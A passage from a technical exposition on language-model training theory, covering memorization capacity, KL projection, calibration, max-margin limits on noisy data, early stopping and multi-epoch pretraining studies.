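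The upper bound applies to the hardest corpora, in which contexts recur many times with finely graded frequencies. Most long contexts in real text are one-hot, and these can be much easier to fit. Suppose the tokens' weight vectors are spaced around a circle, and each one-hot context has a two-dimensional embedding that points at its next token. That token then has the highest logit, and scaling up the weights takes the loss to zero. One angle per context is enough, instead of $V-1$ numbers. Counting contexts therefore can't determine whether a model could fit a mostly one-hot corpus, though counting bits comes much closer.

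### Counting bits

Suppose someone wants to send a training corpus of $D$ tokens to a friend. They could send the model's weights first, and then the text, compressed with the model's predictions. If the training loss is $L$ bits per token, the compressed text takes about $LD$ bits. No lossless code can be shorter on average than the entropy of the source, so on average over corpora

$$L \;\ge\; \text{source's floor} \;-\; \frac{\text{bits in the weights}}{D}$$

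*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) states the same limit in terms of "unintended memorization", the information a model holds about a particular dataset beyond what knowledge of the source would provide. Such memorization can't exceed the information in the weights.

Their example of a modern model is Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from 2024 with 8 billion parameters. It takes up about 32 gigabytes on disk, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, so it has 0.017 bits of storage per training token. The earlier estimates put the source's floor at about 2.15 bits per token and the sample's floor, for whole-document contexts, at no more than 0.038. Those estimates come from other corpora and tokenizers, but the differences don't change the conclusion that a model of this size can cover less than 1% of the distance from the source's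 floor to the sample's. It can't separate the one-hot contexts either, since separation would let the loss on them go to zero.

Models can't use all of their storage for memorizing. To measure how much they can use, Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style transformers on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. A sequence of 64 random tokens from their vocabulary of 2,048 contains 704 bits. The number of bits the model has stored about a sequence is 704 minus the sequence's length after compression with the trained model's predictions. As the training set grew, the total across all sequences rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added only 9%. These models had at most about 20 million parameters, and the figures are lower bounds because training may have missed better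 solutions.

The number isn't a universal constant. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the method to two-layer transformers that had to learn random answers to short arithmetic questions, and measured only 0.785 bits per parameter. Applied to 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the figures give:

| Assumed storage per parameter | Total storage (billion bits) | Storage per training token (bits) |
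|---|---|---|
| 32 bits, everything on disk | 256 | 0.017 |
| 3.6 bits, Morris and colleagues | 28.8 | 0.0019 |
| 0.785 bits, Song and Ye | 6.3 | 0.0004 |

The gap is narrower for the largest models. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model could store 0.24 bits for each token of the same corpus, about a ninth of what it would need to reach the sample's floor. At 2.1 bits of unpredictable information per token, a model could memorize fewer than two tokens per parameter, while Llama 3 8B was trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. Fine-tuning sets, covered in the next section, are often small enough for a model to memorize in full.

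Morris and colleagues also tested models on deduplicated web pages. When the training set was very small, a model given the first 32 tokens of a training sequence could always complete it. As the set grew, the success rate on training text fell until it almost equaled the rate on unseen text. They also tried to tell training sequences from new ones by their loss. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 171 million training sequences, their formula predicted a score of 0.55, where 0.5 is random guessing, and they measured 0.546. The formula predicts a score of 0.5 for any model trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter. On average, such a model has about the same loss on its training text as on new text from the same source.

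Spare capacity doesn't guarantee fast memorization. Song and Ye found that the time a model takes to fit random labels grows exponentially with the share of its capacity that the labels fill. Their fitted curve gives about 37 passes through the data when the labels fill a tenth of the capacity, and about 3,100 when they fill half. When trained on real arithmetic, some models with more than enough capacity to memorize the training answers learned the general rule without memorizing first.

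### The closest distribution a model can express

To see what training converges to instead, take the linear model from the previous section, with a fixed embedding $h_j$ for each context and a trained weight vector $w_z$ for each token. Its loss is the sample's floor plus the average KL divergence,

$$\sum_j \pi_j\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\hat p_j \,\|\, q_W(\cdot \mid j)\big)$$

where $\pi_j$ is again the share of positions at which context $j$ occurs. Minimizing cross-entropy is therefore the same as finding the distribution in the model's class with the smallest average KL divergence from the data. Statisticians call this a KL projection.

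The gradient with respect to one token's weights is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{CE}}{\partial w_z} \;=\; \sum_j \pi_j\,\big(q_W(z \mid j) - \hat p_j(z)\big)\,h_j$$

and setting it to zero gives

$$\sum_j \pi_j\, q_W(z \mid j)\,h_j \;=\; \sum_j \pi_j\, \hat p_j(z)\,h_j \qquad \text{for every token } z$$

The right side adds up the context embeddings, weighted by how often $z$ followed each context. The left side does the same with the model's probabilities. At the optimum, the two sides are equal in every coordinate. If one coordinate is always 1, the model's average probability for each token equals that token's frequency in the sample. If another coordinate is 1 for contexts about medicine and 0 for all others, the model's average probability for "doctor" over the medical contexts equals the word's frequency there, even though its probability for each individual context can be wrong.

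The loss is convex, so any weights that satisfy these equations are optimal. Write $q^\star$ for the resulting predictions. The equations also imply that for any other weights $W$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, q_W) \;=\; \mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, q^\star) \;+\; \mathrm{KL}(q^\star \,\|\, q_W)$$

with all three terms averaged over contexts. The first term on the right is the cost of the model's limits, and no amount of training removes it. The second is zero only if $q_W$ makes the same predictions as $q^\star$ on the training contexts, so the optimal predictions are unique even when the weights aren't. If the model can match all the frequencies, the first term is zero and $q^\star$ is the sample's own distribution.

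In a full network the embeddings also change, but the averages still match for the learned embeddings wherever training brings the last layer's gradient to zero. Weight decay makes the match slightly inexact. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|^2$, the observed average minus the predicted one equals $\lambda w_z$.

### When some logits still diverge

The loss may have no minimum at finite weights even if the model can't reach the entropy floor. This happens when there is a direction in weight space that, for every context, changes the logits of all tokens in the support equally and raises no other token's logit by more. For at least one context, the direction must also lower the logit of some token outside the support relative to those in it. Moving along such a direction always lowers the loss, so no finite weights are optimal. If no such direction exists, the loss has a minimum at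 finite weights.

This condition is weaker than NTP-separability, under which the logit of every token outside the support can be lowered relative to those inside it after every context. It is the counterpart of quasi-complete separation in logistic regression. The condition always holds if some vocabulary entry never occurs in the sample and one embedding coordinate is constant, because the entry's weight on that coordinate can decrease without bound. Gradient descent with small enough steps drives the loss to its infimum, whether or not finite weights attain it, and the predictions on the training contexts approach $q^\star$.

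The previous section gave two small samples with one-dimensional embeddings that a model can't fit. One is separable but fails NTP-compatibility, and the other is compatible but not separable. If both contexts occur equally often, training leads to these predictions:

| Sample and context | Observed "doctor" / "lawyer" / "run" | Limit of the model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Not compatible, embedding 1 | 0.75 / 0.25 / 0 | 0.55 / 0.45 / 0 |
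| Not compatible, embedding 2 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0 | 0.60 / 0.40 / 0 |
| Not separable, embedding 1 | 0.75 / 0.25 / 0 | 0.30 / 0.15 / 0.55 |
| Not separable, embedding 2 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0.22 / 0.05 / 0.73 |

In the first sample, "run" never occurs, and its logit diverges. The logit gap between the other two words converges in each context, to values that match the observed average for "doctor" but not its frequency in each context. The observed average is proportional to 1 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.50 = 1.75, and the predicted average to 1 × 0.55 + 2 × 0.60 = 1.75. The model gives "doctor" a higher probability after the context where it is less common, because doubling the embedding doubles the logit gap.

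In the second sample, all the weights stay finite. Only "run" ever follows the second context, but its predicted probability converges to 0.73 instead of 1. Training therefore makes a model nearly certain about a one-hot context only if other contexts don't push the same weights in the opposite direction.

### Two contexts with one embedding

The conflict is easiest to see when a model can't distinguish two contexts at all. Suppose the first occurs at 80% of positions and the second at 20%. "Doctor" follows the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2, and otherwise the next word is "lawyer". If both contexts have the same embedding, the model has to give them the same prediction. The matching condition sets it to the overall frequency of "doctor":

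$$0.8 \times 0.9 \;+\; 0.2 \times 0.2 \;=\; 0.76$$

The logit gap is finite, at $\ln(0.76/0.24) \approx 1.15$. The cross-entropy is 0.551 nats, which is 0.191 above the floor of 0.360 because the two contexts share an embedding. Most of this excess comes from the rarer context, where the KL divergence is 0.696 nats, compared with 0.065 for the common one.

Both words follow both contexts, so no token is outside either context's support and there is no margin to maximize. The frequencies determine which word the model ranks first. If the two contexts swapped weights, the prediction would be 0.34 and the model would rank "lawyer" first. The ranking changes when the first context's share falls below 3/7, or about 43%.

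Sharing an embedding also affects tokens that are missing by accident. Suppose "run" follows the second context 5% of the time and never follows the first. With separate embeddings that can fit both contexts, its logit after the first context would fall forever, but with a shared embedding, its probability settles at 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 after both. A model with far fewer parameters than its contexts require must constantly share embeddings like this, which limits how many of the sample's accidental zeros can turn into margins and often improves predictions on new text.

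### Rare long answers

How often different kinds of text occur can also decide what a model writes. Tsilivis and colleagues studied training data in which some examples include intermediate steps and others give only the answer. Their main task is parity, which means finding the product of $d$ numbers that are each +1 or −1. A long example contains the running products $x_1$, $x_1x_2$ and so on up to the answer, then an end marker. A short example contains only the answer and the end marker. Let $p$ be the proportion of long examples.

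Each step of a long example is easy to learn, since it needs only the previous product and one more input. The short examples require the product of all the inputs in a single step, which neural networks find extremely hard to learn from examples. To a model that hasn't learned it, the short answer looks like a coin toss. The best such a model can do is to match the frequencies that remain:

- The first token is $x_1$ in every long example and, by chance, in half of the short ones. Its probability is $p + (1-p)/2 = (1+p)/2$, which is always above one half.
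- After $x_1$, the example continues with $x_1x_2$ with probability $2p/(1+p)$ and ends with probability $(1-p)/(1+p)$.

Greedy decoding outputs the most likely token at each step, so it writes $x_1$ and then stops if $2p < 1-p$, that is, if $p < 1/3$. In that case, its answer is right half the time. If $p > 1/3$, it writes out the full calculation and is always right.

| Proportion of long examples | Probability of continuing after $x_1$ | Accuracy of greedy decoding | Accuracy of sampling |
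|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 50% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 100% | 75% |

Tsilivis and colleagues found this threshold in experiments with transformers, then proved it for a series of linear classifiers trained by stochastic gradient descent with a weight penalty. In the transformers with 25 inputs, accuracy under greedy decoding changed at a proportion of about one third. With 50 inputs and a proportion of 0.25, it was still no better than guessing after 50,000 steps of 256 fresh examples, or 12.8 million examples in all. When they sampled from the models instead, long answers appeared with probability $p$ and the accuracy was $(1+p)/2$, as in the last column. The models had learned the long calculation, but greedy decoding never produced it.

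Even a shallow transformer can represent parity, so the cause isn't a lack of parameters. The model class in the KL projection should therefore include only the distributions that training can find in the available time, which may be far fewer than the architecture can represent. Runs with 11 or 12 inputs support this reading, because some of those models eventually learned parity from the short examples too, and greedy decoding succeeded without any change in the proportion of long ones.

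The exact threshold depends on the format. In a second experiment, GPT-2 models were trained on 808,000 examples to multiply numbers of four, five or seven digits, and the threshold was close to one half, as it should be for a calibrated model. Only the short examples begin with a particular marker, so the first token determines the format, and the model chooses the more common one. Frequency alone isn't sufficient, however. With seven digits and 10% long examples, none of three runs learned the long calculation at all.

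Results with a pretrained model were less clear-cut. Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on grade-school word problems, with reasoning in 5% of the examples. Accuracy and answer length both increased over 30 epochs, but accuracy leveled off below that of a model trained with reasoning in every example. The parity calculation doesn't carry over directly because the model had already seen a lot of other mathematics.

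Reinforcement learning fixed the problem quickly in most of these settings. In its simplest version, the model generates answers and then trains only on the correct ones. For parity, all long answers are correct and half of the short ones are, so each round doubles the odds of a long answer. The proportion of long answers rises from 5% to 9.5%, 17%, 30% and then 46%. Greedy decoding switches to the long calculation when the proportion passes one third, in the fourth round, though the model has not become better at computing parity in one step.

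### Calibration without reaching the floor

The model that gives two contexts the same embedding is wrong about both, but it is calibrated. When it gives "doctor" a probability of 0.76, "doctor" follows 76% of the time. More generally, a model can be calibrated even when its loss is far above the entropy floor, as long as certain small changes to its predictions can't lower that loss.

Suppose a model answers many questions with a confidence of 70%, but only 60% of those answers are right. On these questions, multiply the probability of its top answer by $e^{\varepsilon}$, then divide the probabilities of all answers, including the top one, by their new total so that they sum to one again. At $\varepsilon = 0$, the derivative of the average loss on these questions is

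$$\text{confidence} - \text{accuracy} \;=\; 0.7 - 0.6 \;=\; 0.1$$

A slightly negative $\varepsilon$ therefore lowers the loss. Reducing the confidence to 60% saves 0.023 nats per question. If no change of this kind helps at any confidence level, confidence must equal accuracy at every level. The converse also holds, because the loss is convex in $\varepsilon$. This is the same argument that led to matching feature averages, with the model's own confidence as the feature.

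Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, proved this equivalence for whole answers. They group answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same, and define a model's confidence as the total probability of its most likely group. This confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of the top group's probability, based only on the confidence, can lower the loss. The model doesn't need to be optimal in any other way.

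Applying the theorem to real language models takes two further steps, which are only partly proved. The first is to assume that pretraining leaves no easy improvements unused. The second is to identify which improvements are easy. A language model generates one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely it has to adjust its first token before it has written anything. Nakkiran and colleagues showed that a small circuit can make these adjustments if it is given the probability, at each point in the answer, that the answer will end up in the top group. They therefore predict that a model will be calibrated when it can easily estimate the distribution of its own answers from the question alone.

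To test this, they ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of four datasets, two mathematical (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2) and two factual (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). For each question they sampled 50 answers and grouped them by meaning, using another language model where text matching wasn't enough. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence and checked whether that group was correct.

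Base models, which have had only next-token training, were well calibrated in nearly all tests where they answered directly in a phrase or a sentence. Models below a billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. We would expect this if calibration depends on having no easy improvements left rather than on closeness to the entropy floor. A small model gets more answers wrong, but it can be correspondingly less confident.

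Calibration often failed in two other settings. One was further training with methods that don't minimize cross-entropy. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident, and Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B to narrow down the cause. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers with cross-entropy were better calibrated than a third version, which was also trained on people's preferences between answers. The theorem gives no reason to expect calibration after preference training. The reinforcement learning in the parity experiments also moves a model away from the frequencies in its data, in that case deliberately.

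The other was written reasoning in mathematics, where even base models were underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 sampled answers was almost always right but often had only a modest lead. If 30 of the 50 samples agree, for example, the confidence is 60%, although that answer is nearly certain to be correct. To correct this, the model would have to predict, before it starts reasoning, how often its reasoning will end in each answer. The same models were calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately.

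Nakkiran and colleagues tested this explanation by training a small add-on for Qwen2.5 models of five sizes to predict each model's own distribution of answers from the question. The settings where the add-on predicted this distribution well were also the ones with low calibration error. The test covers only Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, so it supports the explanation but doesn't rule out others.

These results cover only the model's confidence in its top answer, on questions that resemble the pretraining text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect failures on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because the correct answers differ systematically from what people usually write. A model that matches the frequencies in its training text will repeat a common mistake, with a confidence that reflects how often the mistake appears in that text.

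## Separable samples from a noisy source: repeated data and fine-tuning

A pretraining corpus holds far more unpredictable information than a model can store, but a small dataset may not. A model trained on a few thousand fine-tuning examples for many passes can come to rank the recorded token first almost everywhere. The max-margin theorems then describe the limit that training approaches. If the source is noisy, this limit is a poor model of the source, because it assigns probability close to 1 to tokens that appeared in the sample by chance.

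### A thousand contexts

Suppose "doctor" follows every context with probability 3/4 and "lawyer" with probability 1/4. The sample has 1,000 distinct contexts, each occurring once, and "doctor" follows 750 of them while "lawyer" follows the other 250. The loss floor is 0.562 nats for the source and zero for the sample. The model has one shared weight $b$ and a separate weight $c_i$ for each context, and the logit gap between "doctor" and "lawyer" in context $i$ is $b + c_i$. A new context has no weight of its own, so the model's prediction there depends only on $b$.

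Every example pushes on the shared weight, but only one pushes on each separate weight. Starting from zero with a step size of 1, gradient descent brings $b$ close to ln 3 in about 25 steps, while the separate weights have hardly moved. It then fits the individual contexts much more slowly:

| Steps | Average loss on the sample | Probability of "doctor" in a new context | Average loss in new contexts |
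|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.008 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0008 | 0.98 | 1.03 |

The shared weight $b$ grows because it is positive in the max-margin solution. The shortest weights that give every recorded word a lead of at least 1 have $b$ close to 1/2, with separate weights of about 1/2 in the "doctor" contexts and −3/2 in the "lawyer" contexts. Their squared length is about 750, compared with 1,000 without the shared weight. As the weights grow in this direction, $b$ grows with them, and the model's probability for "doctor" approaches 1 in contexts absent from the training data.

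The model ranks "doctor" first in new contexts throughout, which is the best possible ranking. Only its probabilities get worse.

### Stopped training and its limit

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that the same thing happens across a wide class of two-label problems. The inputs are Gaussian vectors, and the probability of a plus label is a logistic function of $w^* \cdot x$, where $w^*$ are the true weights. No classifier can separate the source because the labels are noisy, but the sample is almost surely separable because the inputs have at least as many effective dimensions as there are examples.

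They track the logistic loss on new data, the error rate, and a calibration error, which is the average squared difference between the model's probability and the true one. This calibration error is a stricter standard than calibration in the earlier sections, because the model's probability has to be right for each input, not just on average over inputs to which it assigns the same probability.

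For every problem in this class, there is a stopping time at which the loss on new data approaches the minimum possible for the source as the sample grows. The calibration error is at most half the excess loss, so it goes to zero too. That time is roughly when the training loss falls to the true weights' loss on the same sample. A developer doesn't know the true weights, so the theorem guarantees that a good stopping time exists but doesn't provide a usable rule for finding it.

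The proof starts from an inequality that holds for any smooth convex loss $\hat L$, any comparison point $u$ and a small enough step size $\eta$, when training starts from zero:

$$\frac{\|w_t - u\|^2}{2\eta t} + \hat L(w_t) \;\le\; \hat L(u) + \frac{\|u\|^2}{2\eta t}$$

As long as the training loss is at or above $\hat L(u)$, the distance from $w_t$ to $u$ can't exceed the length of $u$, so $w_t$ is at most twice as long as $u$. If we take $u$ to be the true weights, gradient descent matches their training loss before its own weights become much longer than they are. Standard results on short weight vectors then imply that the loss is also low on new data.

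If training never stops, the weights keep growing without bound in the max-margin direction. Wu and colleagues proved that the loss on new data then goes to infinity and the calibration error stays above a positive constant. In a noisy source, any fixed direction misclassifies some share of new examples, and the loss on each grows in proportion to the length of the weights. In the table above, each further unit of $b$ eventually adds 0.25 nats to the loss.

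Fitting every training label can also raise the error rate. Wu and colleagues studied problems in which only a few features matter and the number of dimensions is somewhat larger than the number of examples $n$. In these problems, the error rate of any interpolating classifier, meaning one that fits every training label, exceeds the best possible rate by at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$. Halving this bound requires raising the number of examples to the fourth power. An interpolating classifier therefore needs exponentially many examples to reach a small excess error, while stopped gradient descent needs only polynomially many.

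Their simulation used 2,000 dimensions and 1,000 examples. The variance of input dimension $i$ scaled as $1/i^2$, and only the first 100 true weights were nonzero. When gradient descent was stopped at a suitable point, the loss and the error rate on new data were both close to their best values. Both rose again as it began to fit every label.

### Early stopping as an L2 penalty

An L2 penalty limits the length of the weights directly. It replaces the training loss by

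$$\hat L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

For two labels, zero weights have a loss of ln 2 and no penalty. Any weights longer than $\sqrt{2\ln 2/\lambda}$ have a penalty above ln 2, so they can't be optimal. The optimum is therefore finite for every positive $\lambda$, even on separable data, and it is unique if the loss is convex.

Stopping after $t$ steps has a similar effect to a penalty with $\lambda = 1/(\eta t)$. For any smooth convex loss, Wu and colleagues proved that the stopped weights and the penalized weights are at most 45 degrees apart and their lengths differ by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415. In the example with a thousand contexts, a penalty of 0.001 gives "doctor" a probability of 0.75 in new contexts, and stopping after 1,000 steps gives it 0.76. A penalty of 0.0001 gives 0.82, and stopping after 10,000 steps gives 0.85.

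On separable data, both methods approach the max-margin direction as the penalty shrinks or training continues. The distance between the two paths also goes to zero if the examples nearest the boundary span the same space as all the inputs. Otherwise it can grow forever, though extremely slowly, as Wu and colleagues showed with a dataset of two examples.

Language model developers usually apply weight decay through AdamW, a version of Adam that multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step. This limits weight growth, as adding a penalty to the loss does, though the two methods aren't quite the same. Adam typically changes each weight by no more than about $\eta$ per step, so a weight can't settle much above $1/\lambda$ in magnitude. At the common setting $\lambda=0.1$, this limit is about 10.

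### How much there is to gain from stopping

Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, asked whether any other method could beat stopped gradient descent. In their setting, the inputs form two Gaussian clouds, one for each label, and a fixed share of the labels is flipped at random. The logistic model no longer gives exactly the right probabilities. Training stops when the weight vector is four times as long as that of the best linear rule, so choosing when to stop again requires knowledge that a developer doesn't have.

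For inputs whose variance falls quickly from one dimension to the next, they proved that no classifier's worst-case excess error can shrink at a faster rate. If the variances fall like $1/i^2$, the rate is $n^{-2/3}$. For interpolating linear classifiers, the excess is at least of order $1/\log n$ when the number of dimensions is about $n \log n$. Going from a thousand examples to a million divides $n^{-2/3}$ by 100 but $1/\log n$ by only 2. Buna and colleagues also removed the assumption that only a few features matter.

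The earlier paper *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* (Ji, Li and Telgarsky, 2021) covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, where gradient descent trains only the input weights. The inputs must be bounded, but the label noise can follow any pattern. With enough examples, enough hidden units and training stopped at a suitable point, the loss, error rate and predicted probabilities all approach their best possible values.

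This theorem shows that stopping is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. Ji and colleagues give evidence for necessity only in one input dimension, where they show that a classifier that fits every noisy label, and doesn't vary wildly between neighboring points, can't reach the best possible error rate. For example, suppose the inputs lie on a line and "doctor" has probability 3/4 everywhere. In one sixteenth of the gaps between neighboring examples, both neighbors have the label "lawyer", so the classifier predicts "lawyer" there and is wrong 75% of the time instead of 25%. This raises the error rate by about 3 percentage points however many examples there are.

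Large image classifiers can often fit noisy labels without getting worse on new images. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 5,600 correctly labeled pictures of cats and dogs, plus 1,400 pictures of cars randomly labeled "cat" or "dog". They tested the networks on new pictures of cats and dogs. Small or shallow networks got worse as they learned the random labels. Larger and deeper convolutional networks reached their best error rate only after they fitted every random label, and stopping early gave no visible gain. The pattern also held in variants with cross-entropy and data augmentation, and when the randomly labeled pictures were themselves cats and dogs.

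To find out how this is possible, they analyzed a solvable model that predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs through a fixed similarity function, called a kernel. The kernel has a linear part of strength $\mu_1$, which learns the rule shared by the examples, and a remainder of strength $\mu_\star$, which can fit individual labels without much effect elsewhere. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is random, the error rate keeps falling until every label is fitted exactly when

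$$\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_\star} \;\le\; \left[\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right]^{-1/2}$$

With 20% random labels, the threshold is 0.83. Above it, stopping early is better, though for the kernel mapped in detail the gain was only tenths of a percentage point. At the threshold, the fully fitted model has a lower error rate than a model using any other kernel in the family, stopped at any time. Above the threshold, the best L2 penalty also beats the best stopping time, so the two methods aren't interchangeable.

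This is consistent with the theorem that logistic loss on new data goes to infinity. The kernel model uses square loss, which is lowest at a score of exactly +1 or −1, so its weights stay finite when it fits every label. With logistic loss, the weights grow without limit even if their direction classifies new inputs very well. A model can therefore fit noisy labels without ranking new inputs any worse, but if it keeps training on cross-entropy, its probabilities still end up too close to 0 or 1. This matters for language models because developers judge them by cross-entropy and users sample from their probabilities.

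### Repeated passes over the same text

Pretraining in a single pass avoids the problem because every batch is a fresh draw from the source. Interest in repeated passes has grown because computing power is increasing much faster than the supply of text. Four recent studies trained language models on small fixed corpora until the loss on held-out text began to rise.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) used similar model sizes and mostly a billion tokens. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) used corpora as small as 10 million tokens and no weight decay in its main experiments. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang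 and colleagues, 2026) trained one model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens for 100 epochs.

The table lists the epoch with the lowest held-out loss, first under a fairly standard recipe and then after a change intended to reduce overfitting. The last column uses Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits of storage per parameter.

| Study | Parameters | Unique tokens | Best epoch, standard recipe | Best epoch after the change | Storage per token (bits) |
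|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 300M | 200M | 8 | 16, more weight decay | 5.4 |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.4B | 200M | 4 | 8, more weight decay | 25 |
| Min | 153M | 1B | 40 | 240, smaller batches and new recipe | 0.55 |
| Min | 1.5B | 1B | 8 | 32, smaller batches and new recipe | 5.4 |
| Yang and colleagues | 85M | 100M | 9 | about 13, four models averaged | 3.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | 150M | 75M | 16 | 28, random input tokens | 7.2 |

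Larger models reach their best epoch sooner. On 100 million tokens, Yang and colleagues found that the best epoch fell from 21 to 6 as the models grew from 11 million to 680 million parameters. The effect of corpus size is less clear. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the best epoch fell from 14 to 9 as the corpus grew from 10 to 100 million tokens, but Min found that larger corpora tolerate more passes, as did Kim and colleagues. Both Min and Kim's group adjusted weight decay and other settings to each corpus, which may explain the difference.

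Under repeated training, held-out loss turns upward whether or not the model could memorize the whole corpus. At a loss of around 3 nats, or 4.3 bits, per token, the smallest model in Min's study can store only about an eighth of the unpredictable information in its training text, yet it still overfits, though much later than the large one. Repeated training does harm once the damage from learning accidental patterns in the sample outweighs the benefit of what the model is still learning about the source, even if the model never separates the sample.

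The corpora aren't strictly separable either, because many training windows start with the same token but continue differently. So Ji and Telgarsky's mixed case, with a finite offset and a growing part, describes them better than the pure max-margin theorem does.

### What regularization and ensembles change

Kim and colleagues found that the usual weight decay of 0.1 was much too weak for repeated data. The best values were 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest. With a decay of 0.1, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one. With the tuned values, held-out loss fell steadily as model size increased, and their fitted curve levels off at 3.43 nats, compared with 3.75 for the best run without the extra regularization.

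The usual weight decay of 0.1 probably has so little effect because training ends long before the decay can balance the updates. With the learning rate, batch size and eight epochs chosen for the largest model, training takes about 6,100 steps. Over those steps, a decay of 0.1 shrinks a weight that gets no other updates by only about a quarter, while a decay of 3.2 shrinks it almost to zero. At 0.1, the finite optimum that weight decay creates therefore has little influence on the result.

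Min also found that batch size matters. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, reducing the batch from 512 sequences to 64 lowered the best held-out loss from 3.124 to 2.977 nats, reached at epoch 20 instead of epoch 8. At the same training loss, a model trained with noisier updates seems to fit fewer chance patterns in the sample. Batches of 16 did worse than batches of 64 because the extra steps kept lowering the training loss without improving predictions on new text. Changing the weight decay made much less difference at a batch size of 64 than with large batches.

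Three further changes lowered the loss to 2.946. The first reshuffled the documents and packed them into new windows every epoch, so the same next tokens appeared after different text. The second used one matrix for both the input and output embeddings, and the third applied weight decay to that matrix. The output embeddings are the last-layer weights that Thrampoulidis's theorem describes, so this decay acts directly on the part of the model that would otherwise grow. Sharing the matrix without the decay gave little or no improvement.

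Changing the text itself also helps. Chen and colleagues replaced 15% of the input tokens with random ones but kept the original next tokens as targets, which lowered the best held-out loss from 4.015 to 3.841 nats. Their best combination reached 3.805 by replacing a smaller share of tokens, training on some sequences in reverse, and sometimes using a token further ahead as the target. As with repacking, the contexts differ each time a document is repeated, so memorizing any one of them helps the model less.

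An ensemble averages the logits of several models trained separately on the same text. For 200 million training tokens, Kim and colleagues estimated that an unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models would reach a loss of 3.34 nats, lower than the 3.43 they estimated for a single model of unlimited size. Training each member for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay lowered the ensemble estimate to 3.27, although it made each member worse on its own. Letting both the size and the number of models grow without limit gave an estimate of 3.17. These limits are extrapolations, but the measured loss of an ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models was already below 3.43. A single 300-million-parameter model trained partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight reached 3.36, versus 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size.

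Yang and colleagues give a theory of what averaging can remove, for a simpler model with square loss. Let $C_{\text{self}}$ be one member's expected squared error and $C_{\text{cross}}$ the expected product of two members' errors on the same input. An ensemble of $E$ models then has the loss

$$C_{\text{cross}} + \frac{C_{\text{self}} - C_{\text{cross}}}{E}$$

The first term includes errors that all members share because they saw the same data. The second comes from random differences between the members, and averaging divides it by $E$. In the case Yang and colleagues analyze, which has no label noise, only the second term keeps growing late in training, so a larger ensemble can usually train for longer. In the example with a thousand contexts, averaging would change nothing, because every run that starts from zero weights ends with the same weights.

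Their language models behaved broadly as the theory predicts. Together, four models of 85 million parameters had a held-out loss 0.16 nats below that of one model twice as wide, for the same amount of training. Across six model sizes, the best epoch grew with the number of models $E$ like $E^{0.27}$, so four models could train for about 1.5 times as long as one. A good part of the overfitting in these experiments must therefore come from chance differences between runs rather than from a direction determined by the data alone, like the max-margin direction in a linear model.

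These experiments provide little evidence about very large corpora. Min extrapolated that a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion unique tokens would have a best stopping point of about 214 epochs, which would take more than 20 years to reach. That is far outside the measured range, and Min offers it only as an illustration.

### Predictable and unpredictable tokens

If overfitting comes from treating accidental continuations as certain, it should do the most harm where the source is most random. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, where they continued pretraining existing models on 100 million tokens of mathematical text, mixed with general text. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose for about 50 epochs and then dropped sharply.

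They divided the held-out tokens by how confidently the original model predicted them. On the most predictable half, the loss quickly fell almost to zero and stayed there for up to 180 epochs. On the least predictable quarter, the loss fell at first and then rose markedly. The overall rise in held-out loss therefore came from the unpredictable tokens.

We would expect this from a noisy source, where certainty about the next token adds nothing to a model's loss after a context with one plausible continuation but adds a lot after a context with several.

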